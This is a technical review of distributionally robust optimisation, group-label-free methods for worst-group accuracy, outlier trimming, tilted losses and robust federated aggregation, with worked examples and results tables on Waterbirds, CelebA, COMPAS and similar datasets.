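The chi-squared ball is larger than it needs to be to cover the minority. In the running example, moving all the weight to the minority multiplies the weights of ten examples by 10 and those of the other 90 by 0. The divergence is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, far below the radius of 81. The ball also contains reweightings that put all the weight on about 1.2% of the data, so chi-squared DRO can concentrate on far fewer examples than CVaR at 10%.

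Searching through all these reweightings sounds expensive, but each problem has an equivalent form, its dual, that requires a search for only one number, a loss threshold η:

CVaR = min over η of [ η + (1/α) × E(ℓ − η)₊ ]

chi-squared loss = min over η of [ η + √(1 + r) × √( E(ℓ − η)₊² ) ]

Here (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which an example's loss ℓ exceeds the threshold η, or zero if it does not. Examples below the threshold have no effect on training at that step. Above it, CVaR gives every example the same weight, while the chi-squared version weights each in proportion to its excess. In the chi-squared version with a threshold of 0.3, an example with a loss of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with a loss of 0.5, and one with a loss of 0.1 does not count. Hashimoto and colleagues tune η as a setting and train the model by ordinary gradient descent on the average of (ℓ − η)₊².

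### When the ceiling is loose

The ceiling works best when losses differ between groups but not within them. In the running example, every minority example has a loss of 0.9 and every majority example has a loss of 0.1, so the worst-off 10% are exactly the minority. If instead 81 majority examples have a loss of zero and nine have a loss of 1, the majority's average loss is still 0.1, but the worst-off 10% are now those nine and one minority example. CVaR is 0.99, still close to the minority's 0.9, but nine tenths of the weight is on majority examples.

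In the worst case that Hashimoto and colleagues describe, a group has a low average loss but a tail of high losses as large as the smallest group, so DRO improves a group on which the model already does well. The upper bound on group loss is also loose for classification errors, which count as 0 or 1. If a model misclassifies 10% of all examples, its CVaR at 10% is 1, whichever groups those examples come from. Mislabelled examples can also loosen the bound.

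Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss examples that DRO protects may not belong to the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Users who leave

Hashimoto and colleagues developed the method for services that retrain on their own users' data. In their model, the expected size of each group changes from round to round:

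users next round = users now × ν(group's loss) + new users

The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises, so a group's size depends on how well earlier models served it.

A model trained with ERM may serve two groups equally well at first but not later. Suppose a service predicts one number for everybody, group A needs the answer 1, group B needs −1, and the loss is the squared error. When the groups are the same size, ERM predicts 0 and both have a loss of 1. If group A grows to 51% of users, the prediction moves to 0.02, A's loss falls to 0.96, and B's rises to 1.04. If the share of users who stay is exp(−loss), 38% of A's users stay but only 35% of B's, so the next model's prediction moves further towards 1. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that in this example any small disturbance to the balance between the groups eventually widens the gap between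 them.

DRO can provably stop this process if the chi-squared loss stays low enough in every round. No group's share then falls below α, so the ceiling still applies to every group. The required level depends on how users react to errors, so the condition is hard to check in practice.

They tested the method in the simulation in which nearly all of the minority had left under ERM. A single linear classifier could serve both groups well, but the best classifier for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. Under ERM, the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. Under chi-squared DRO, it stayed at about 80%, and it was 75% even when the minority made up only 1% of users.

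They also tested text autocompletion with 1,000 online workers. They trained ten simple next-word predictors, five with ERM and five with DRO, on a set of 366,361 tweets in African-American English or Standard American English. The share of African-American English in the training data ranged from 10% to 90%. For each predictor, 50 people retyped ten tweets in one dialect and another 50 retyped ten in the other. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

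Hashimoto and colleagues used the answers to simulate how the two user groups would change over time. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, and slightly lowered both figures for the majority. The ratings came from real people, but no real service gained or lost users, and the researchers assigned each person a dialect to type, which they did not necessarily speak. Comments also suggested that people valued completion more for slang than for common words, which the training loss did not account for.

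### Guessing the minority from a first model's errors

On larger datasets, CVaR helps much less than the theory might suggest. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, compared it with a simpler method that guesses the minority once and then keeps to the guess. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited time and collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
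2. Train a new model with ERM on all the data, repeating each of the collected examples a fixed number of times.

Because ERM learns the majority first, an early model's errors include many minority examples. Training has to stop before the network memorises these examples, or it will make no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, a first stage of 40 to 60 passes through the data worked well, while much shorter or longer stages did worse.

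The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR | No | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Averaged over the four datasets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, while CVaR closed about 21%. The missing labels did lower accuracy for other groups. Average accuracy on CelebA was 88.0% with Just Train Twice and 92.9% with group DRO.

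The first model's errors identify the minority groups only roughly. On Waterbirds, they included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, a group that made up 19% of the errors and 1.2% of the training data. Landbirds on water made up about another 27% of the errors, based on the rates Liu and colleagues report. More than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class.

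*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* gives a formula for how many of the errors should come from minorities. Suppose the background matches the bird in a share ρ of the images, and the first model's prediction follows the background in all but a share ε. Then:

minority share of errors = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives 72%. The share in Liu and colleagues' experiment was only about 46%, probably because the formula leaves out class imbalance.

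The extra waterbirds on water helped. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the collected examples, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced every collected example with a random one from the same group, it fell by only 0.7 points, so it hardly mattered which individual images the first model got wrong. The method seems to work mainly by rebalancing groups and classes, much as methods that use group labels do.

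CVaR also gives more weight to high-loss examples, but it selects them again at every step. Liu and colleagues tracked its selection during training on Waterbirds. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the selected examples, and at some points the selection included only 20% of this group. On CelebA, the best setting of α was so small that CVaR selected only 13% of the blond men. To test whether changing the selection lowers accuracy, the researchers updated the list of errors in Just Train Twice during the second stage. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes through the data and 77.1% with an update every ten. They could not explain why a fixed list works better.

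### Weights from a second model

Lahoti and colleagues restrict the choice of examples in another way. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning, trains two models in alternation. A learner makes the predictions, and an adversary assigns each example a weight λ based on its features and label:

minimise over θ: max over φ of Σ λ_φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) × ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Training updates the adversary's parameters φ to raise the weighted loss and the learner's parameters θ to lower it. The inputs stay unchanged, so this is not adversarial training, despite the similar name. The weights average 2 and are never below 1, so this method, unlike CVaR, cannot drop an example from training.

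CVaR can put extra weight on any set of high-loss examples, even scattered ones. The adversary can do this only for examples it can distinguish by their features and labels. A simple adversary can therefore raise the weight of a whole region of the data where the learner does badly, but it has difficulty singling out isolated examples. On the small datasets in the study, a linear adversary worked best.

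Lahoti and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The figures for the worst-off group by race or sex were:

| Dataset | ERM | Chi-squared DRO | Adversarially reweighted learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

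The gains over ERM were small, and there was none on COMPAS. But the researchers used no group labels at any point, because they chose the settings by overall AUC. The smallest group on Adult gained more, from 0.875 to 0.942. Part of the effect again came from balancing classes. Only 23% of people in Adult have a high income, and the adversary gave all of them high weights, including those the learner already classified correctly.

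The method depends on a link between the groups and the data the adversary receives. A linear model could infer race from the other features and the label with 90% accuracy on Adult, but only 61% on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues could not claim that the method helps groups that leave no trace in the features or labels. COMPAS also has unreliable labels, which may explain part of the poor result there.

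### Predictions that flip

Just Train Twice looks for the minority early in training, before the network has memorised it. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) instead looks for signs of memorisation in a fully trained ERM model. It blurs every training image by a fixed amount and checks whether the predicted class changes. The blur removes fine detail but keeps colours and large shapes, so a prediction based on the background should stay the same, while one that depends on memorised details is more likely to change.

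On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 69.6% of waterbirds on land and 70.7% of landbirds on water, but for only 3.5% of waterbirds on water and 7.3% of landbirds on land. Because there are so many landbirds on land, only 169 of the 462 flagged images came from the two minority groups.

Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new model that saw the four resulting groups equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. Equal sampling with the true group labels reached 85.8%, so the guessed groups provided about four fifths of that gain. They helped less with landbirds on water, where accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% with true labels.

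The method does not require choosing when to stop training the first model, an important setting in Just Train Twice. The evidence for the method comes from a single run on one dataset. Kumar did not test other amounts of blur or compare the method with earlier ones under the same conditions.

### Choosing settings

The results for CVaR and Just Train Twice in the first table involved group labels after all. Liu and colleagues did not use them to train the models, but they chose settings such as α, the length of training and the number of repetitions by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. They then repeated the choice using average accuracy, which requires no group labels. They also tested Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model alongside the final one and gives more weight to examples that the biased model finds difficult. The worst-group test accuracies,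 in percent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Without labels, Just Train Twice did about as well as ERM with default settings had done in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, where ERM scored 60.0% and 41.1%. Choosing settings by average accuracy led to longer training and weaker penalties on large parameters, and under those conditions networks memorise the minority.

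*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) found the same conflict. Choosing a training coefficient without group labels raised average accuracy by 2.1 points over a control model but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points. Even choosing settings with group labels does not always protect the worst group. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) tested a loss that combines the average with a smoothed maximum over individual examples. The loss's main setting was chosen by worst-group accuracy, but the model was still right on only 18.5% of test examples in the worst group, compared with 89.9% of all test examples.

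When labels help, a small number may be enough. Liu and colleagues cut the validation set for Waterbirds to a tenth of its size, or 119 images, and Just Train Twice still reached 86.9%. With half that number, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with 993 labelled images, a twentieth of the original set. Labelling a hundred or a thousand images takes much less work than labelling a whole training set, but somebody must still know which groups to label. The 119 Waterbirds images also contain more of the minority than a random sample of the training set would, because the validation set is more evenly mixed.

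Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproducibility study used a more typical sample, with two examples of each minority group in most validation sets. They tested several methods first with true group labels and then with labels inferred by clustering heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that a model relies on. For four of the nine dataset versions, the clusters were too poor to use. On two others, group DRO's accuracy, averaged over the groups, was higher with the inferred labels than with the true ones (64.2% against 61.3%, and 59.6% against 56.3%). Errors in the labels should not improve a method that depends on them, and Delzer and Bender attribute such results to the tiny validation groups.

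With so few examples, choosing settings by worst-group performance can even make the worst group's results worse. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) tested this on data designed so that the model with the lowest total loss was not the one with the lowest worst-group loss. Choosing by worst-group loss gave the worst group better results than choosing by total loss with 26,000 training examples, but sometimes gave it worse results with 260, because the estimate of its loss was so noisy. As a compromise for data with many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) proposes choosing by the average accuracy of the three worst groups. The resulting models had higher worst-group accuracy on test data than models chosen by the accuracy of the single worst group.

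### Stand-ins for group labels

If the validation data has no group labels, developers can divide it into artificial groups and choose the model with the best accuracy on its worst group. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, use an ERM model's predictions to split each class into two groups on which the model behaves as differently as possible. They retrain the network's last layer on equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples from each class, taken from other held-out data. They choose the number of examples that gives the best accuracy on the worst artificial group.

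Without any group labels, this procedure reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA. Choosing the settings with true labels instead gave 89.4% and 84.6%, so the artificial groups worked about as well. They did better when the true labels were incomplete. On UrbanCars, an image dataset with a spurious feature that the available group labels do not cover, the procedure without labels reached 82.1%, compared with 79.6% for balanced last-layer retraining and 73.1% for group DRO, which both used the incomplete labels.

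The approach works only if the model's predictions reveal the groups, which they do when the model relies on a spurious feature. On the datasets with spurious correlations, the share of minority examples differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two artificial groups in a class. The difference was only 0.8 points for the CivilComments class that contains the minority, and between 1 and 2 points for two of the MultiNLI classes. Because the artificial groups in these classes had almost the same mix of real groups, performance on the worst one was a poor guide to performance on the real minority. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore did not apply the label-free version to these datasets.

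*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses a similar stand-in for true worst-group accuracy. Its method repeatedly separates examples the model gets right from those it gets wrong, and stops when accuracy on the worst of the resulting validation groups drops by more than chance would explain. The paper reports that accuracy on this worst validation group closely follows true worst-group accuracy on its five datasets.

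SAGE, a method from Luo and colleagues, clusters the training images by their features, fine-tunes an image generator on the clusters, and produces extra images for the rare ones. It also generates a validation set in which all clusters are equally common, and retrains the classifier's last layer on it. Without any group labels, SAGE reached worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 88.9% for group DRO. Its average accuracy on CelebA was 90.1%, about five points below ERM's.

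By 2026, methods without group labels had come within a few points of group DRO on these two datasets. Both datasets have a single, well-known spurious feature that is easy to see in the images, and researchers developing new methods on them can check the true worst-group accuracy as they go. Developers can't do this on their own data if nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Lahoti and colleagues point out that even if a method works, this is then difficult to verify in a real application.

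## What happens to a minority when training discards outliers?

Training that discards high-loss examples tends to discard minority examples along with the bad ones, because a model that does badly on a small group has high losses on that group's examples. The group can still benefit if enough of the discarded examples are mislabeled. Experiments have shown both harm and benefit, but many measure gaps between groups rather than the minority's own accuracy.

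### Trimming the highest losses

The trimmed loss counts only the examples that the model fits best. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, minimise it over both the parameters and the choice of examples:

minimise over θ and S: Σ over i in S of ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

S is a subset containing a fixed fraction τ of the training examples. Finding the best combination of θ and S is intractable in general, so their algorithm alternates between the two:

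1. Train a first model on all the data.
2. Compute the current model's loss on every training example.
3. Keep the fraction τ with the lowest losses.
4. Retrain or update the model on those examples only, and go back to step 2.

An example that drops out in one round can return in a later one if its loss falls. The method relies on networks learning clean examples first. Shen and Sanghavi gave wrong labels to 40% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that models early in training were more accurate on the correctly labelled images. For linear models, they proved that each round brings the parameters closer to the true ones, up to an error due to noise. One condition is that τ, the share of examples kept, must be smaller than the share of clean examples, so the method always discards some clean data.

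In return, a few bad examples can no longer ruin the model. Statisticians measure this protection by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad examples that can push the parameters arbitrarily far off. *Outlier-robust neural network training* (Okuno and Yagishita, 2023) reports that for linear regression with 100 examples and the usual squared loss, the breakdown point is 1%, so a single bad example is enough. It rises to 11% if training keeps only the 90 best-fitting examples.

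In the running example, keeping the best 90% removes the whole minority. The average loss on the remaining examples is 0.1 instead of 0.18, so the fit looks better although the model is the same. Trimming also widens the gap between this model and the second one, which is better for the minority. Under ERM, the first model's average loss was 0.18 and the second's was 0.21, but after trimming they are 0.1 and 0.2. The first model's loss on the minority could rise from 0.9 to 9 without affecting the trimmed comparison.

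Retraining can then make the exclusion permanent. In the earlier example with one parameter, ERM gave w = 0.1 and a minority loss of 1.31. After trimming removes the minority, the next model trains on the majority alone, which gives w = 0 and raises the minority loss to 1.5. The minority still has the highest losses, so the next round discards it again.

Just Train Twice repeats the examples that an early model gets wrong. On Waterbirds, discarding those examples instead would remove seven eighths of the waterbirds on land.

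### Trimming with a limit for each group

In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) divided COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, by label and sex. The smallest of the four groups, reoffenders of one sex, had the highest loss throughout training, so discarding the examples with the highest loss at any point would remove a larger share of that group than of any other.

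They flipped 10% of the training labels, choosing the flips that hurt accuracy most, and trained a linear classifier with and without trimming. On clean test data, they measured the equalised odds disparity, which is the largest difference between any group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate among people with the same true label. Trimming raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6%, but it also raised the disparity from 0.123 to 0.145. On Adult, the income dataset, the disparity rose from 0.070 to 0.087.

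These increases are weak evidence of harm. The increase on COMPAS is about as large as the variation between runs, and the one on Adult is smaller. Both COMPAS models are also little better than chance. A wider gap does not show that the smallest group lost accuracy.

Roh and colleagues' own method keeps the trimming but limits each group's share of the selected examples. Each pass through the data has four steps:

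1. Sort the examples by loss, with the lowest first.
2. Go down the list and keep each example, unless this would exceed the total allowed or give a group more than its permitted share of the examples with that label.
3. Weight the kept examples so that each group counts for exactly its permitted share, and train on them.
4. For each label, raise the permitted share of the group with the higher loss.

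Suppose the 100 people in the running example all have the same label, and the permitted shares are 90% for the majority and 10% for the minority. Plain trimming keeps all 90 majority examples and none of the minority examples. With the limit on shares, training keeps the 81 best-fitted majority examples and the nine best-fitted minority examples, so each group loses a tenth of its data.

On COMPAS, this method lowered the disparity to 0.044, with an accuracy of 52.1%. The weights in step 3 contributed more to the reduction than the limit in step 2. With the weights alone the disparity was 0.110, and with the limit alone it was 0.152, no better than plain trimming. The method requires a group label for every training example and the fraction of labels that are clean. Roh and colleagues assumed this fraction was known in their experiments.

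### One parameter, two directions

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, put the two opposite treatments of high losses into one formula:

minimise over θ: (1/t) × log[ (1/n) × Σ exp(t × ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)) ]

When the tilt t is near zero, the formula gives ERM's average loss. As t increases, the result approaches the highest loss of any example, and as t becomes more negative, it approaches the lowest. During training, each example's influence on the parameters is proportional to exp(t × ℓ). A positive tilt therefore gives high-loss examples more influence, as CVaR does, and a negative tilt gives them less, like a gradual form of trimming.

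In the running example, the minority has 10% of the influence at t = 0, 35% at t = 2 and 2% at t = −2. The sign also determines which model training selects:

| Tilt | First model (losses 0.1 and 0.9) | Second model (losses 0.2 and 0.3) | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = −2 | 0.14 | 0.21 | First |
| t = 0 (ERM) | 0.18 | 0.21 | First |
| t = 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | Second |

No value of t can separate a minority example from a mislabelled one with the same loss, so someone has to decide beforehand how to interpret high losses. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, a longer account of the method, that ignoring outliers may be the wrong choice if there is reason to think those points matter.

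Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, tested negative and positive values of the tilt parameter t on the same simulated task, in which 10% of the examples belonged to a rare class. With t = −0.2, the classifier missed about half of the rare class. It found more of them with t = 0.2 but also raised more false alarms.

### When the labels really are wrong

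Label noise can damage a small class more than a large one. Suppose a dataset has 20 common examples for every rare one, and someone shuffles 30% of the labels at random. About 29% of the examples labelled as rare are then wrong, compared with about 1.4% of those labelled as common. Reducing the influence of wrong labels could therefore help the rare class most.

Li and colleagues ran this experiment on HIV-1, a biological dataset. The accuracies on the rare class, in percent, were:

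| Method | Clean labels | 30% of labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.3 | 24.0 |
| Loss designed for noisy labels | 50.3 | 32.4 |
| A form of DRO | 62.2 | 5.1 |
| Tilting at two levels | 83.6 | 77.8 |

With shuffled labels, the noise-resistant loss raised rare-class accuracy by eight points. DRO helped when the labels were clean but did great harm when they were noisy, presumably because it gave more weight to mislabeled examples. The last method used a negative tilt within each class and a positive tilt between classes. It could separate the two aims because it used each example's assigned class.

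Trimming also narrowed the gap in some of Roh and colleagues' experiments. On synthetic data with 10% of labels flipped, it raised accuracy from 66.5% to 71.6% and lowered the equalised odds disparity from 0.557 to 0.424. When they flipped labels in only one group on COMPAS, the disparity under ERM was 0.668, far higher than with the ordinary flips, so the noise itself probably caused most of the disparity. Trimming reduced it to 0.573. But in a similar attack on one group in Adult, trimming raised the disparity from 0.095 under ERM to 0.144.

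### Rare examples that look like errors

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why even a better filter may be unable to remove wrong examples while keeping rare ones. In Feldman's model, the data consist of many subpopulations, such as a particular species of bird photographed from a particular angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. A dataset of n examples will include some of them exactly once.

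When a training set of n examples contains only one example from a subpopulation, that subpopulation might make up about 1/n of the data, or it might be so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. In the first case, other members will appear among future inputs, and learning the example's label will help with them. One example is not enough to tell which case applies. A learner that ignores all such examples therefore loses accuracy on subpopulations of the first kind, and avoiding that loss requires fitting examples from the second kind as well.

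Feldman calls a label memorised if the model predicts it much more reliably when the example is in the training data than when it is not. The cost of failing to fit single examples has a lower bound:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + c × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

Here c is the expected share of a subpopulation that has appeared once. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Each example that is the only one from its subpopulation then adds at least 0.47/n to the expected error if the model fails to fit it. Such examples make up about 17% of the data, and a model that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15% with ten classes.

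An example that is the only one from its subpopulation tends to have a high loss until the model memorises it. A method that discards high-loss examples early in training is therefore likely to remove it, which lowers accuracy on rare subpopulations. Feldman uses the same reasoning to explain why compressing a model, or training it with strong privacy guarantees, lowers accuracy more for less frequent groups. This reasoning does not justify keeping every suspicious example. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the model can learn the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

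*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists three conditions for this argument: rare subpopulations together make up a substantial part of the data, such as 5–10%; the learner cannot tell atypical examples from noise; and few labels are wrong. Fitting one member of a subpopulation must also improve predictions for the others. This often failed on Waterbirds, where ERM fitted all 56 waterbirds on land but still misclassified many new ones. Keeping rare examples may be necessary for good minority accuracy but does not guarantee it.

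Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 models on random subsets of the data and scored how strongly each image was memorised by comparing the models trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of the images had high memorisation scores. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for an equally large random set, even though the memorised images included mislabelled ones as well as atypical ones. The difference is small, and the study did not measure accuracy for demographic groups.

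Accuracy on 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set) depended strongly on at least one memorised training image of the same class. For 1,298 of them, it depended on only one, so discarding that training image could make the model fail on the test image.

Okuno and Yagishita found that a flexible neural network can fit outliers even when it is trained with a trimmed loss. They add a penalty on sharp variations in the model's output, which makes isolated points harder to fit. If Feldman is right, the penalty could also make rare but valid examples harder to fit.

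### Attackers and unusual hospitals

Some outliers are planted deliberately, as in a backdoor attack, where someone adds training images with a hidden mark and a wrong label so that the model later misclassifies any image with the mark. Shen and Sanghavi found that models early in training were less accurate on the planted images too, and used trimming to remove them.

In federated learning, robust training treats whole participants as possible outliers. Hospitals, for example, keep their patients' records and send a server only changes to the model's parameters, which the server averages. A single faulty or malicious hospital can distort this average by any amount, so robust rules replace it. For each parameter, the median rule takes the middle value, while the trimmed mean averages the values left after dropping the highest and lowest. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

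Suppose five hospitals propose changing a parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −4. The average is 0 and the median is 1.0. Using the median prevents an attack if the fifth hospital is malicious, but if that hospital is honest and has unusual patients, the model moves in the wrong direction for them. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) argues more broadly that existing methods often undervalue or exclude participants with rare or minority data.

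Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets with four to six hospitals or regions each. On the heart disease data, the robust rules gave too little influence to the Swiss hospital, which was the smallest, with 30 training patients (6% of the total). But on the breast cancer and skin lesion data, larger participants lost influence. The rules penalised the participants that sent the most atypical updates, regardless of size.

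Weighting hospitals by their number of patients does not solve this. One of the six centres had 53.4% of the skin images, so with these weights it alone determined the median.

Malkani also measured how much accuracy would fall if an honest hospital were excluded, by comparing runs in which the largest hospital attacked with runs in which it was absent. On the skin data, its absence lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points under the robust rules that ignore size, and the attack lowered it by another 2.3 to 3.8. On the heart data, its absence lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 points, while the attack changed the result by no more than 2.6. A defence that mistakenly excludes a large honest hospital could therefore lower accuracy more than the attack it is meant to stop.

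One safeguard is to reduce suspicious participants' influence without removing it entirely. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) does this for lenders that train a shared model. Each lender reports a score F between 0 and 1 for how far its model departs from equal opportunity, and the server gives that lender a weight proportional to η − F, with η slightly above 1. At η = 1.01, scores of 0.2 and 0.8 give weights in the ratio 0.81 to 0.21. This formula keeps every weight above zero, whereas an earlier rule reduced one participant's weight to zero on a Taiwanese credit dataset. But the method assumes that attackers report their scores honestly, and an honest lender whose data produce an unfair model also loses influence.

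Defending against attackers is also harder when federated training tries to help participants with high losses. One method multiplies each participant's update by that participant's loss, so for the same gradient, a loss of 0.9 produces an update nine times as large as a loss of 0.1. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the server cannot distinguish a badly served participant's large update from an attacker's by size alone. Its defence also checks whether an update could have come from some mixture of the known classes, using 20 trusted examples of each class. It rejected between 0% and 9.7% of honest high-loss updates.

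Effective defences can greatly benefit the worst-off participants, because successful attacks harm them too. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured accuracy for the worst-off 10% of participants under whichever attack hurt each method most. It was 1.3% with the trimmed mean, 9.8% with Krum and 63.6% with their own method. However, the theory behind their method assumes that participants differ only in how common each class is, so it does not cover a hospital whose patients show different signs of the same disease.

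## Can one method ignore outliers and still protect a minority?

A method can do both if the bad examples have clearly higher losses than the minority's, or if something other than the loss distinguishes the two. With DRO, bad examples from an attacker or a careless annotator can receive the weight meant for a small group, a problem Hashimoto and colleagues left open in 2018. Several methods now combine DRO with a defence against outliers. Most of their gains are modest, and the largest one on a standard dataset disappears when the settings are chosen without group labels.

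### A few errors can take over the worst case

Suppose three of the 90 majority examples in the running example have wrong labels and a loss of 3.0 each. The other 87 still have a loss of 0.1, and the ten minority examples a loss of 0.9. CVaR at 10% now averages over the three errors and seven of the minority examples:

(3 × 3.0 + 7 × 0.9) / 10 = 1.53

The errors account for 59% of this figure. CVaR would fall by 0.21 if the model learned to reproduce one of the wrong labels, but it would not fall at all if the model learned to get one minority example right, because another minority example with the same loss would take its place.

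Chi-squared DRO is even more sensitive to outliers. At the radius that covers a 10% group, the ball also contains a reweighting that puts all the weight on the three errors. The chi-squared loss is therefore 3.0, and the worst case gives the minority no weight.

Zhai and colleagues looked for this problem in COMPAS. They trained a small network on 5,049 records with ERM, CVaR and chi-squared DRO, and measured accuracy for four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. Both forms of DRO did worse than ERM, on average and for the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. The DRO losses fell steadily, so the optimisation was working.

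The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under an ERM model, retrained the model, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 examples, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM became slightly worse, but both forms of DRO became much worse and unstable again.

The flipped labels are stronger evidence than the 1,000 removed records, because the flipped labels are certainly wrong and the removed records may be correct. Models predict reoffending correctly in only about 69% of COMPAS cases, so many of the removed records probably describe people who behaved unexpectedly. Removing them makes DRO look better, but could exclude people the model serves badly.

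### Dropping the highest losses first

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, applies the two opposite treatments of high losses one after the other:

minimise over θ: min over P′ of [ max over Q near P′ of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ]

P′ can be any distribution that remains after removing a fraction ε of the training data. The inner maximum is ordinary DRO around P′. Training works on small batches of examples, and each step goes as follows:

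1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch and sort the examples by loss.
2. Set aside the fraction ε with the highest losses.
3. Compute the CVaR or the chi-squared loss of the rest.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower it.

As with the trimmed loss, an example that drops out at one step can return later.

In the running example, with ε = 3%, the method drops exactly the three errors, and CVaR at 10% returns to 0.9, the minority's loss. With ε = 10%, it also drops seven of the ten minority examples. On the remaining examples, CVaR at 10% is only 0.37, because two thirds of the examples it averages are majority examples the model already fits well. So ε has to be at least the share of errors, but not much larger.

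Even with the right ε, the method fails if the errors have lower losses than the minority examples. If the three wrong labels had a loss of 0.8 each, setting aside the 3% of examples with the highest losses would remove three minority examples and keep all the errors.

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. On CelebA they used 16 overlapping groups, which combine hair colour with sex, age, hair style and whether annotators had rated the person attractive. The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

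| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared DRO with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO scored higher than the corresponding form of DRO every time, but the only large gain over ERM was on CelebA. There, CVaR with DORO beat ERM by 18 points and plain CVaR by six. The average accuracy of CVaR with DORO was 92.9%, compared with 95.0% for ERM and between 82% and 84% for plain CVaR and both chi-squared methods. On COMPAS all five methods were within two points of each other, and on CivilComments the differences were about as large as the measurement uncertainty.

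On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest with ε = 0.5%, or about 800 training images, and fell when ε was larger. Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5% of the images are outliers. The size of the smallest group may also matter. Blond men make up 0.85% of the images, so a method that discards 1% could in principle discard all of them.

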